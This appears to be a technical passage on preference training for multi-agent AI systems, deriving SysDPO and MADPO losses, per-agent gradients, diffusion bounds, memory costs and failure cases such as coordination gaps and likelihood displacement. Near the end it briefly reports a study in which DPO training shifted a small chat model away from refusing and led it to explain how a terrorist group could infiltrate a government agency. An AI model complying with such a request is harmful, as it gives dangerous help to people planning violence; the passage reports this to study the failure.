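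The most important point for systems of several models is that $z^w$ and $z^l$ are entries in a dataset. The program samples nothing during training, so the loss is a smooth function of the parameters, as in ordinary training on existing text.

The recorded answers also don't have to come from the current model, as the samples for a score-function estimate do. The DPO loss fits a judge's choice between two given texts, and the Bradley–Terry formula for that choice doesn't depend on who wrote them. Old data can still be a poor choice if it contains few answers like those the model now gives. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions.

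### One factor per text

Wang and colleagues released their SysDPO method in February 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. SysDPO replaces the probability of an answer in DPO with the probability of the whole exchange $s$, which consists of all the messages and the final output.

To write that probability down, they draw the system as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points and arrows in which nobody can follow the arrows back to where they started. Each point is a text: the request, a message or a final output. An arrow runs from a text to every text whose author read it. The texts that an author read are the parents of what it wrote. If the exchange consists of texts $t_1,\dots,t_n$, and agent $k(i)$ wrote text $t_i$, then

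$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{k(i)}\big(t_i\mid \text{parents of } t_i\big)$$

This is the factorised likelihood. (The formula in the paper has a single product over pairs of indices, which would count some factors several times if read literally, but the paper's worked examples have one factor per text.) In the hint example, the likelihood is $p_A(y)\,p_B(z\mid y)$, and that example's table of four outcomes lists its values.

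The programmer knows this graph, whereas in statistics such a graph is usually an assumption about how the world works. An agent's output depends only on its prompt and its own random draws, and the programmer decides what goes into each prompt. The product is therefore exact if the graph is complete, including any notes file that two agents both read.

For the cat pictures, the factors are the probability of the captions given the request and the probability of each picture given its caption. Wang and colleagues also use the example of a mixture of agents, in which three models each answer the request, models that have read those answers write three more, and a final model reads the second round and writes the output. The likelihood then has seven factors, one for each text.

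SysDPO-Direct, the version of the method for recorded messages, trains on triples $(x, s^w, s^l)$ of a request, a winning run and a losing run. The system answers each request twice, and a program saves every message. A person compares only the two final outputs, and the run with the better output wins. Each message gets its run's label, even if the winning run contained the worse message.

The loss is the DPO loss with exchanges in place of answers:

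$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(s^w\mid x)}{\bar p(s^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(s^l\mid x)}{\bar p(s^l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The logarithm turns the product over texts into a sum. Let $\Delta_k$ be agent $k$'s log-ratio on its own text in the winning run minus its log-ratio on its own text in the losing run. Then the loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta M)\right],\qquad M=\sum_k \Delta_k$$

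Treating the exchange as one long output also keeps the DPO derivation valid. The normaliser cancels only if the winner and the loser respond to the same input, as two exchanges that both start from $x$ do. Agent B, however, may have read different hints in the winning and losing runs, in which case the normalisers for its two answers would differ. The derivation therefore does not justify a separate DPO loss on B's answers.

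Wang and colleagues also proved, under strong assumptions, that a system which minimises this loss reproduces people's preferences over final outputs.

### The gradient for each agent

The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, which equals $\sigma(-t)$. The derivative of the loss on one pair with respect to $M$ is therefore $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$. Agent $k$'s parameters $\theta_k$ affect $M$ only through $\Delta_k$, and the reference model's part of $\Delta_k$ is constant. By the chain rule,

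$$\nabla_{\theta_k}L=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big(\nabla\log p_k^w-\nabla\log p_k^l\big)\Big]$$

where $p_k^w$ is the probability that agent $k$ gives its own recorded text in the winning run, given the recorded texts it read, and $p_k^l$ is the same for the losing run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, derive the same gradient for their method MADPO, which trains agents that work on one task in parallel.

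The expression in the large round brackets raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the winning run and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the losing run. Each agent can compute it without access to the other agents' parameters. Only the weight $\sigma(-\beta M)$ links the agents, and it is a single number per pair of runs, shared by all of them.

Before training, every agent equals its reference model, so $M=0$ and the weight is 0.5. If training has raised $\beta M$ to 2, the system already favours the winning run and the weight is 0.12. If $\beta M$ is −2, the system favours the losing run and the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that even a single model could degenerate when they left the weight out.

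The shared weight is the only difference between the joint loss and giving each agent its own loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_k)$ on the same texts. On the first update the two methods are identical, because every weight is 0.5. They differ later in training. For example, if $\beta=1$ and Agent B's $\Delta$ for some pair has reached 3 while Agent A's is still 0, the joint loss gives both agents a weight of 0.05, whereas separate losses would leave A's weight at 0.5. Joint training therefore barely adjusts any agent once their combined probabilities fit the judge's choice, even if one agent produced the whole change. An agent that writes long messages will often produce most of the change, because its log-ratio is a sum over more tokens.

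SysDPO-Direct doesn't differentiate through messages. Agent B's log-probability depends on the hint, but the hint is a recorded constant that doesn't change with Agent A's parameters. The straight-through and Gumbel-softmax methods estimate how B's output would respond to a slightly different message. SysDPO-Direct makes no such estimate, so A learns only which of its messages were in winning runs and which were in losing ones.

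### The hint example again

The two agents start at $a=0$, $b_1=\ln 4$ and $b_0=\ln(2/3)$, and $\beta=1$. In the winning run, A sent hint 1 and B answered 1. In the losing run, A sent hint 0 and B answered 0. Both agents still match the reference model, so the weight is 0.5.

- Raising $a$ changes the log-probability of hint 1 at a rate of 0.5 and that of hint 0 at a rate of −0.5. The difference is 1, and the derivative of the loss is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5.
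- B gave the winning answer a probability of 0.8 after hint 1, so the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $b_1$ is 0.2. The losing run doesn't involve $b_1$. The derivative of the loss is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1.
- B gave the losing answer a probability of 0.6 after hint 0, and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $b_0$ is −0.4. Subtracting it gives 0.4, and the derivative of the loss is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2.

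All three derivatives are negative, so gradient descent raises the three logits. With a step size of 1, $a$ rises to 0.5, $b_1$ to 1.49 and $b_0$ to −0.21. The loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.44, and the probability of the preferred answer rises from 0.60 to 0.68. The pair's weight at the next step is 0.35.

Other pairs give A different signals. Suppose people always prefer answer 1, and the dataset contains pairs of independent runs in which one answer was 1 and the other was 0. There are four kinds of pair:

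| Winner's hint | Loser's hint | Share of pairs | Derivative for $a$ | For $b_1$ | For $b_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/12 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | −0.208 | −0.167 | −0.250 |

One pair in twelve pushes $a$ the wrong way because the worse hint happened to precede the better answer, but pairs that push $a$ the right way are six times as common.

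The probability of the preferred answer has slopes of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.12 with respect to $a$, $b_1$ and $b_0$, and each average in the table is −2.08 times the corresponding slope. This is because the average derivative of $\log p(s)$ over runs with the preferred answer, minus the average over the other runs, equals the gradient of $P(z=1)$ divided by $P(z=1)\,P(z=0)$. Here that product is 0.24, and half of 1/0.24 is 2.08. So on pairs from the current system, the first step of SysDPO-Direct goes in the same direction that the score-function estimator would give on average with the labels "winner" and "loser" as the reward. After that step the two methods differ, because the recorded pairs no longer come from the current system and their weights are no longer equal.

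In the third and fourth rows, A gets no signal because both runs contain the same message. The message's log-ratio appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel for every value of $a$. Such a pair trains only the agents that come later. Five of the twelve pairs in this example are of this kind.

Long messages are rarely identical, but any shared opening cancels in the same way. If two messages share their first 30 tokens, those tokens contribute nothing to the margin. After the first difference, the contexts differ too, so even identical words no longer cancel. Because identical messages cancel completely, Agent A is left untrained if the data come from running it once and sampling two answers from Agent B, or if it decodes greedily and sends the same message every time.

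### Frozen agents and tools

Many systems contain frozen agents, parts that are not trained, such as a search engine, a calculator or a model behind a company's API. A frozen agent is identical to its reference model, so its log-ratio is zero on every text and drops out of $M$. Training therefore doesn't require computing the agent's probabilities or loading it.

Other agents still read the frozen agent's texts, and those texts still influence which run is preferred. If B is frozen in the hint example, the derivative for $a$ on the first pair is still −0.5. Unlike continuous relaxation, SysDPO-Direct needs only B's recorded answers to train A. For comparison, Wang and colleagues froze the language model in one experiment and the image generator in another, each time training the other model with the same loss.

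They justify leaving out tools by assuming that a tool's output is deterministic and setting its factor to 1. This assumption is stronger than necessary. The factor for a search engine that returns different results on different days also cancels, as long as the engine's behaviour given a query does not depend on the parameters being trained. Liu and colleagues use this weaker condition. In their derivation, the trained and reference agents act in the same environment, so the probabilities of its outputs cancel.

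### Repeated turns and shared weights

A graph without cycles might seem to exclude conversations, in which A writes to B and B writes back. But the points in the graph are texts, and a text never depends on one that comes later. If A drafts an answer $y_1$, B criticises it in $y_2$ and A revises it into $z$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p_A(y_1\mid x)+\log p_B(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\log p_A(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

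Writing out a loop this way, with one point per turn, is called unrolling. Agent A's gradient is now a sum over its two texts, and both terms have the same weight $\sigma(-\beta M)$. Liu and colleagues write the general case as a sum over turns, with each agent's probability conditioned on everything it has seen and written so far. The winning and losing runs can have different numbers of turns. If an agent decides when to stop, that decision is part of its text and has a probability like any other token.

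The same method works when agents share weights. One model can act as both the writer and the critic, with different instructions for each role, and Wang and colleagues' graph for the cat pictures uses the same image generator three times. The shared parameters then appear in several factors, and their gradient is the sum of the gradients from those factors, which standard software computes automatically. Sharing saves memory because one model and one frozen copy serve every role, but a change that improves the critic can make the writer worse. With separate weights, training one agent can't alter what another does with the same prompt.

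### A bound for image generators

The loss depends on the probability of every text or image that a trainable agent produced. A language model gives this probability exactly, but an image generator such as Stable Diffusion does not. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise $z_T$ and removes a little of it in each of $T$ steps until it reaches the image $z_0$. Many paths of noisy images lead to the same final image, so its probability is an intractable integral over all of them.

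Wang and colleagues adapted Diffusion-DPO, a method that Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024 for single image generators. The probability of one complete path is a product with one factor per step:

$$p(z_{0:T}\mid y)=p(z_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)$$

where $y$ is the caption and each factor in the product is a normal distribution. The noisy images play the part of messages that the model sends to itself, and the dataset contains only the finished pictures. The derivation fills this gap in four steps.

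1. Replace the log-ratio of a picture with the average log-ratio of a path that ends in it. The program gets such paths by adding noise to the finished picture. (A variant called D3PO uses noisy images from the model's own generation process instead, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).)
2. Write the sum over the $T$ steps of a path as $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step.
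3. Move the average over steps and noisy images outside the function $-\log\sigma$. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. The new loss is therefore an upper bound on the old one.
4. Replace the log-ratio of a single step with a difference between two prediction errors. A diffusion model works by predicting the noise in an image, and its weighted squared error $\ell$ equals, up to a constant, the divergence between the true denoising step and the model's step. The constants cancel between the trained model and its reference.

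After these steps, the log-ratio of each picture becomes

$$T\left(\ell_{\text{ref}}-\ell_{\text{trained}}\right)$$

The term for a picture is positive if the trained model predicts the noise in that picture better than the reference model does. The log-ratio of the captions is still exact, and the program adds both terms to the margin as before.

The third step saves most of the computation because the program can apply the sigmoid after evaluating one random step per update, instead of all $T$ steps, often 1,000. The bound can be loose, though. If $\beta M$ is 3 for half of the steps and −1 for the other half, the loss at its average is 0.31, but the average loss is 0.68.

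The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper states as a theorem that the final expression is an upper bound on the SysDPO loss. Strictly, it bounds the loss obtained after the first step of the derivation, which approximates the probability of a picture with an average over paths taken from a different process. This approximation can err in either direction. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) likewise describes Diffusion-DPO as an upper bound on a loss over whole trajectories, followed by an approximation of the step probabilities.

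The approximation also affects the language model, because both models share one weight. A random step with an unusually large prediction error changes $M$, which changes the size of the update to the captions.

Diffusion models share another weakness with language models. The loss depends only on the difference between winner and loser, so it can fall while the winner becomes less likely. If the winner's log-probability drops by 1 and the loser's by 3, $M$ rises from 0 to 2 and, with $\beta=1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. *Diffusion-SDPO*, a later training rule, shrinks the loser's part of the gradient just enough that, to a first approximation, an update doesn't increase the winner's prediction error. It applies to single image generators, but the image generator in a compound system could use it too.

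### The training loop and its memory cost

For agents that write text, the whole procedure is as follows.

1. Run the system at least twice on each request, with random sampling for every agent that is to be trained. Save each text and the exact prompt that its author read.
2. Have a person or a judge model compare the final outputs, and label one run as the winner and the other as the loser.
3. Let each reference model compute the log-probability of its agent's saved texts, and store the results.
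4. For a batch of pairs, let each trainable agent compute the log-probability of its own saved texts in both runs. Subtract the stored reference values to get $\Delta_k$.
5. Add the $\Delta_k$ to get $M$ for each pair, and average $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$ over the batch.
6. Backpropagate from this average to all the trainable agents, update their parameters, and return to step 4 with the next batch.

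The agents generate text only in the first step. In step 4, each agent processes all the tokens of a saved text in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. Rafailov and colleagues published code for the DPO loss that takes log-probabilities as input, and it works for several agents if the programmer first adds up the agents' log-probabilities for each run. When training a single model, they used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

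Memory is the main constraint. In a common set-up, training all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Two agents with 8 billion parameters each would need about 256 gigabytes, plus room for intermediate results. Their two reference models would add 32 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but step 3 lets the program remove them before training starts. Removing the reference model is harder for a diffusion model, because its reference error depends on noise that the program redraws at each update.

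The agents' gradients share only the weight $\sigma(-\beta M)$, so the agents don't have to be in memory together, which saves even more memory. A program can first compute all the log-probabilities without keeping intermediate results, then use them to compute the weight for each pair. It can then load one agent at a time, recompute that agent's log-probabilities and backpropagate, treating the weight as a constant. This gives exactly the joint gradient but requires one extra forward pass per agent. Agents on different machines could train in the same way by exchanging one number per run.

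Wang and colleagues reduced the resources needed for training by using LoRA on Llama-3-8B, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. LoRA can also make a separate reference copy unnecessary, because switching off the added matrices restores the original model. Training Llama-3-8B together with Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about four hours on two A100 graphics processors.

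*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning needs more memory because developers have to host several large models. Liu and colleagues measured peak memory for MADPO and for MARLHF, their reinforcement learning method with a learned reward model, on pairs of agents that could not see each other's texts.

| Task | Size of each agent | MADPO | MARLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
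| Summarising posts | 1.7 billion | 50 GB | 75 GB |
| Programming | 3 billion | 75 GB | 180 GB |
| Calling functions | 4 billion | 425 GB | 540 GB |
| Planning trips | 4 billion | 85 GB | 160 GB |

In these runs, MADPO and MARLHF both collected new preference pairs between rounds of training, so the figures for MADPO include text generation, which a fixed dataset avoids. With a fixed dataset, MADPO used less memory than MARLHF on three of the tasks. On trip planning it used more, 95 GB compared with 75 GB, possibly because Liu and colleagues split the MADPO run across two GPUs and ran MARLHF on one.

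## What the factorised loss converges to, and when it falls short

Gradient descent can lower the SysDPO-Direct loss for all agents at once, but this helps only if a low loss means a good system. Wang and colleagues proved that it does under ideal conditions. Real systems break those conditions in several ways, and some of these failures remain even with unlimited data.

### The guarantee and its proof

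Wang and colleagues call a system β-perfectly aligned if, for any two final outputs $z$ and $z'$ for the same request $x$,

$$\frac{P(z\succ z'\mid x)}{P(z'\succ z\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z'\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The left side is the odds that a judge prefers $z$ over $z'$. If those odds are 3 to 1 and $\beta=0.5$, an aligned system gives $z$ nine times the probability of $z'$. Even a perfectly aligned system therefore sometimes gives the worse answer.

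Their Theorem 1 states that a system which minimises the SysDPO-Direct loss is β-perfectly aligned, given unlimited preference data from Bradley–Terry judges and three further conditions:

- Every combination of messages and final output has some chance of appearing in the data.
- The reference models are uniform, meaning that they give every possible text the same probability.
- The system can reach the minimum of the loss, so its agents must be able to represent the best distribution over exchanges.

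The proof treats each exchange $s=(y,z)$ as one long answer.

1. Judges see only the final outputs, so the probability that $s$ beats $s'$ is the probability that $z$ beats $z'$. Call it $q$.
2. With a uniform reference, the loss uses $m=\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{p(s\mid x)}{p(s'\mid x)}\big)$ as the predicted probability that $s$ wins. The average loss on this pair is $-q\log m-(1-q)\log(1-m)$, which is smallest when $m=q$. At the minimum, $p(s\mid x)/p(s'\mid x)$ is therefore the judge's odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Call this number $c$.
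3. $c$ depends on the two outputs and not on the messages. Because every combination can occur, the same ratio must hold for two exchanges that share a message, so $p(y,z\mid x)=c\,p(y,z'\mid x)$ for every $y$.
4. Adding up both sides over all messages gives $p(z\mid x)=c\,p(z'\mid x)$. Raising this to the power β gives the definition of perfect alignment.

(One late line of the printed proof swaps the winner and the loser, which does no harm.)

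Ordinary sampling satisfies the first condition in principle, since a softmax gives every token some probability. Greedy decoding and the common practice of cutting off unlikely tokens both violate it. Even with ordinary sampling, no real dataset comes close to covering $10^{250}$ possible messages.

### What the optimum does to the messages

The theorem covers only final outputs. Wang and colleagues do not work out what happens to the messages, but it follows from step 2. With a uniform reference, the best distribution is proportional to $e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's Bradley–Terry score. This expression does not include the message, so at the optimum Agent A sends every possible message with equal probability and Agent B's answer is independent of the message.

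In the hint example, suppose $e^{r/\beta}$ is 3 for answer 1 and 1 for answer 0. A sends each hint half the time, and B gives answer 1 with probability 0.75 after either hint. Wang and colleagues describe the optimal model as one that learns to extract enough information from any message to give a well-aligned answer, though it is simpler to say that B ignores the message.

This is possible only if B receives the request. The image generator in the cat example receives only a caption, yet at this optimum its picture would have to suit the user's request even if the caption were a random string of letters. The third condition of the theorem fails there, as it does in any system where a message carries information the next agent needs and cannot get elsewhere.

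### The optimum with a real reference

Real reference models are far from uniform, and the result is then more useful. The derivation is again an extension of the paper's argument. The formula for the best single model, applied to a whole exchange, is

$$p^*(y,z\mid x)=\frac{1}{N(x)}\;\bar p_A(y\mid x)\;\bar p_B(z\mid x,y)\;e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$$

To split this into one part per agent, let $N_B(x,y)=\sum_z \bar p_B(z\mid x,y)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$. This is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that the original B gives after message $y$. Summing the formula over $z$ gives A's part, and dividing by that gives B's:

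$$p_A^*(y\mid x)=\bar p_A(y\mid x)\,\frac{N_B(x,y)}{N(x)},\qquad p_B^*(z\mid x,y)=\frac{\bar p_B(z\mid x,y)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}}{N_B(x,y)}$$

After each message, B converges to the policy that DPO on a single model would give. A converges to its original distribution over messages, reweighted to favour those after which the original B did well.

In the hint example, $N_B$ is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 after hint 1 and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 after hint 0. A originally sends each hint half the time, so $N=2.2$.

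| Quantity | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A sends hint 1 | 0.50 | 1.3 / 2.2 = 0.59 |
| B answers 1 after hint 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 / 2.6 = 0.92 |
| B answers 1 after hint 0 | 0.40 | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |
| Preferred answer overall | 0.60 | 1.8 / 2.2 = 0.82 |

The single-model formula also gives the last row if we start from 0.6 and ignore the hint. This holds in general, because summing $p^*(y,z\mid x)$ over the messages gives the system's original output probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to the normaliser. So the theorem's guarantee about final outputs holds for any reference, relative to that reference, as long as the agents can represent $p^*$.

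A's share of the improvement is small, and lowering β barely increases it. As β approaches 0, the system almost always gives the preferred answer, but the probability of hint 1 rises only to 2/3. The optimum in that limit is the original system conditioned on having given the preferred answer, and a third of those answers originally followed hint 0. B can make up for a bad hint by itself here, so A's hints don't need to change much.

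### Frozen and random parts

The formula for the optimum can fail when an agent is frozen, even though that agent's probabilities cancel from the loss. The formula requires the trained agents' log-ratio on each run to equal that run's reward divided by β, minus a constant. If B is frozen, the log-ratio comes from A alone, so for a given hint it stays the same whether B answers well or badly, while the reward changes.

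The hint example shows the effect. With $\beta=1$, answer 1 scores $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ and answer 0 scores 0. If B is frozen, a run with hint 1 beats a run with hint 0 in 60% of comparisons, and the loss is lowest when A sends hint 1 with probability 0.600. The penalised reward objective that DPO replaces is highest at 0.608. The difference is negligible here, but the two methods no longer have the same optimum.

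A search engine whose results vary has the same effect as a frozen agent. In deriving MADPO, Liu and colleagues assume that the agents can realise any distribution over full histories, including the environment's responses. Training cannot change how a random environment behaves, so this assumption is exact only in special cases.

### Two agents that cannot see each other's choices

The gap can also be large. Suppose two agents each write half of a report, and each must choose British spelling (0) or American spelling (1) without seeing the other's choice. Readers don't care which spelling is used but want the halves to match. Let $\beta=1$ and let $e^{r/\beta}$ be 27 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so readers prefer a matching report to a mismatched one 27 times out of 28. The agents' logits $a$ and $b$ both start at 0, so their choices initially match half of the time.

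The difference between $\log\sigma(a)$ and $\log\sigma(-a)$ is simply $a$, which makes the margins easy to write down:

| Winner (A, B) | Loser (A, B) | Margin $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | $a$ |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | $-a$ |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | $b$ |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | $-b$ |

If these comparisons are equally common, the loss contains $-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-a)$ and the same expression in $b$. Each expression is convex and symmetric, so its minimum is at 0. The rare comparisons in which the mismatch wins only swap the signs, which doesn't move the minimum. A reader choosing between two matching reports, or between two mismatched ones, picks at random, so those pairs are balanced as well. Training therefore leaves both logits at 0, and the agents still match 50% of the time, however much data there is.

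The factorisation causes this. For independent agents, $p(1,1)\,p(0,0)$ always equals $p(1,0)\,p(0,1)$, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ can make both matching pairs of reports more likely than both mismatched pairs, as the loss requires.

The penalised reward objective has no such difficulty, because it averages the reward over the reports that the agents would actually produce, and they can do well by settling on one spelling. If B chooses 1 with probability $p$, A's best response has logit $\ln 27\,(2p-1)$. Both agents are at their best response when $p=\sigma(\ln 27\,(2p-1))$, which gives $p\approx 0.951$. They then match with probability 0.951² + 0.049², or about 91%. (There is an equally good solution with the other spelling. Exactly at 50% the slope is zero, so training needs a slight lean in one direction to get started.)

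Letting B read A's choice solves the problem for DPO too. The two factors $p_A(y)\,p_B(z\mid y)$ can represent any distribution over pairs of bits, so minimising the loss gives the closed-form optimum. A still picks each spelling half the time, and B copies it with probability 27/28.

| Training method | What B sees | Reports that match |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised DPO, balanced fixed data | nothing from A | 50% |
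| Penalised reward | nothing from A | 91% |
| Factorised DPO | A's choice | 96% |

Real datasets are rarely so balanced. If pairs in which (1, 1) wins or loses were three times as common as pairs in which (0, 0) does, and we left out comparisons between equally good reports, each agent would choose 1 with probability 0.73 and their choices would match about 61% of the time. That improvement comes from which reports happened to be in the dataset.

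Collecting new pairs from the current agents also helps in this example. Once both agents lean slightly towards 1, the new data contain more reports with two 1s than with two 0s, which strengthens the lean. If we again leave out ties, the agents end up matching about 93% of the time.

### What the theory of single models adds

The spelling example is one case of a more general problem that researchers have studied in single models. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO amounts to a projection. A model with limited parameters can express only some reward functions as log-ratios. From these, DPO picks the one whose predicted choices are closest to the judges' real choices, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. DPO finds the true reward if the model can express it, but otherwise the result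 depends on the weights.

In the spelling example, the agents can express rewards that are the sum of a bonus for A's choice and a bonus for B's. The reward for matching has no such component, and its projection onto such sums is zero when the data are balanced.

Gopalan and colleagues also give an example in which DPO makes a model worse. Three answers have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the model starts by giving them equal probability. Its only parameter raises the logit of the first answer and lowers that of the second by the same amount. If nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises the parameter, because the first answer wins most of them. This also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. With $\beta=1$, its probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. This happens even with unlimited data and no labelling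 errors. Optimising the true reward with the usual penalty could not have reduced the average reward, because the model could have kept its starting probabilities.

They object that an earlier example by Ruizhe Shi and others, in which DPO never leaves its starting point, relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward. The same objection could apply to the spelling example, but symmetric rewards are common when agents have to agree on a convention or divide up work, since it often doesn't matter who does which half.

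Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared DPO with reinforcement learning on a reward model, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but no available language model is optimal, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. Training DPO on newly sampled pairs does not always close the gap, and in one case they constructed, it did no better than training on fixed pairs. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward but an optimal language model is available, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning, because it skips the reward-modelling step, which loses information. If both models are limited, either method can do better.

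Independent agents are in the first situation if a reward model takes their combined output as input. The reward model can then detect whether the two halves match, even though neither agent could. This argument for reinforcement learning compares the best each method could achieve, and the advantage may disappear if the reward model is fitted to a few dozen noisy comparisons.

### Who reads what before writing

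A system's information structure specifies which texts each agent sees before it writes. It determines which distributions over exchanges the agents can represent, and so whether they can reach the closed-form optimum. Liu and colleagues distinguish decentralised systems, in which each agent sees only its own history, from centralised ones, in which agents or a coordinator act on everyone's histories. They assume in their derivation that any distribution over histories can be realised. This is reasonable for a coordinator that writes all the texts in a deterministic environment, but for decentralised agents they assume away the spelling problem. They do recognise the issue in their results, where they blame an "information and realizability gap" for the generally poor performance of decentralised agents trained on a centralised system's runs.

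The paper on SysDPO contains both structures for the same system. When Wang and colleagues introduce the factorised likelihood, they write the caption system as

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{3}p_A(y_i\mid x)\,p_B(z_i\mid y_i)$$

so that each caption depends on the request alone. For their experiments, they have the language model write all the captions as a single text $y$, which a program then splits:

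$$p(s\mid x)=p_A(y\mid x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{3}p_B(z_i\mid y_i)$$

The first version could hardly work, because the same model writes each caption from the same prompt without seeing the other two, and so cannot know which of the three cats it is describing. The three pictures are then independent draws from one distribution. Every order is equally likely, so the cats get angrier in the right order at most one time in six, however much the model is trained. Telling the model which caption it is writing would fix the order, but one cat could still be a photograph and the next a cartoon. In the second version, each caption depends on those before it, so the model can keep the style and the animal the same.

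B's lack of access to the request still matters in the second version, for example when B is an image generator that receives only captions. B's best distribution in the closed form depends on $r(x,z)$, so A has to put everything relevant from the request into the caption. The loss can train A to do this, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the result is the best one.

### What finite data leave open

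The loss on a pair depends only on the sum of the agents' margins. With $\beta=1$, for example, it is 0.018 whether A's margin is 5 and B's is −1 or both margins are 2.

The two solutions can be very different systems. In one pair from the hint example, the winner was hint 1 with answer 1 and the loser was hint 0 with answer 0.

| | Margins 2 and 2 | Margins 5 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A sends hint 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
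| B answers 1 after hint 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| B answers 1 after hint 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Loss on the pair | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Preferred answer overall | 0.94 | 0.30 |

The second system gives the preferred answer half as often as before training, when the figure was 0.60.

Gradient descent on this pair alone would not end up there, because it pushes both margins up. But B's parameters also serve other requests. If updates for those requests lower B's margin on this pair, a large margin for A keeps the shared weight $\sigma(-\beta M)$ close to zero, so training on the pair does little to raise B's margin again.

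A pair of runs with the same message would resolve this, because it trains only B. Step 3 of the proof uses such pairs, but they almost never occur by chance when messages are several hundred tokens long. A programmer could create them by sampling two answers to one message, and mix them with ordinary pairs so that A is trained too. Wang and colleagues suggest that SysDPO-Direct may benefit from diverse messages in the data, a different remedy that helps mainly with A.

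### When the winner becomes less likely

Even a single agent's margin can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) says that DPO tends to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero.

The loss can fall while the winning message becomes less likely. Suppose agent A chooses between three messages, each with probability 1/3 at first, and one parameter θ controls how much A uses a certain phrase. The winning message contains the phrase once, the losing message twice and the third message not at all, so their logits are θ, 2θ and 0. The margin between the winner and the loser is −θ, so training lowers θ. At θ = −2, the loss with $\beta=1$ has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. The loser's probability has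 fallen to 2%, but the winner's has also fallen, to 12%, and A sends the third message 87% of the time, even though that message was never compared with another.

*ACPO* (2026) tracked this effect in an image-and-text model. Under standard DPO, the winner's log-ratio rose early in training, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps. The loser's log-ratio also fell. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a more serious case reported by Noam Razin and colleagues. Before DPO training, Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Training moved probability away from refusals, and the model complied.

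Displacement appears to be related to how similar the winner and the loser are. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that an update to one text also affects texts with a related meaning, so lowering the loser's probability can lower the winner's too. This would be a problem for compound systems, because two messages that one agent wrote for the same request are usually much alike, and often one counts as the loser only because the next agent answered badly.

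The consequences could also be worse than for a single model. When both messages lose probability, other messages gain it. Some of these may not be in the data, and B has had no training on how to respond to those. This is a prediction from how the loss works, and the studies above all concern single models. It is easy to check because the training program already computes every agent's log-probabilities. Plotting each agent's log-ratio on its winning texts would show any displacement, and plotting each $\Delta_k$ would show whether any agent's margin is negative.

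*ACPO*'s remedy is to treat the two texts asymmetrically, so that the winner's log-ratio stays fairly steady and most of the change occurs in the loser's. One could apply the same idea to each agent's term in the joint margin.

### Training one agent and ignoring its partner

These weaknesses might suggest going back to training each agent by itself. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, proved a result against that. They model a conversation in which one agent makes a suggestion $a'$ and its partner turns it into an action $a$:

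$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\pi_I(a'\mid s)\,\pi_C(a\mid s,a')$$

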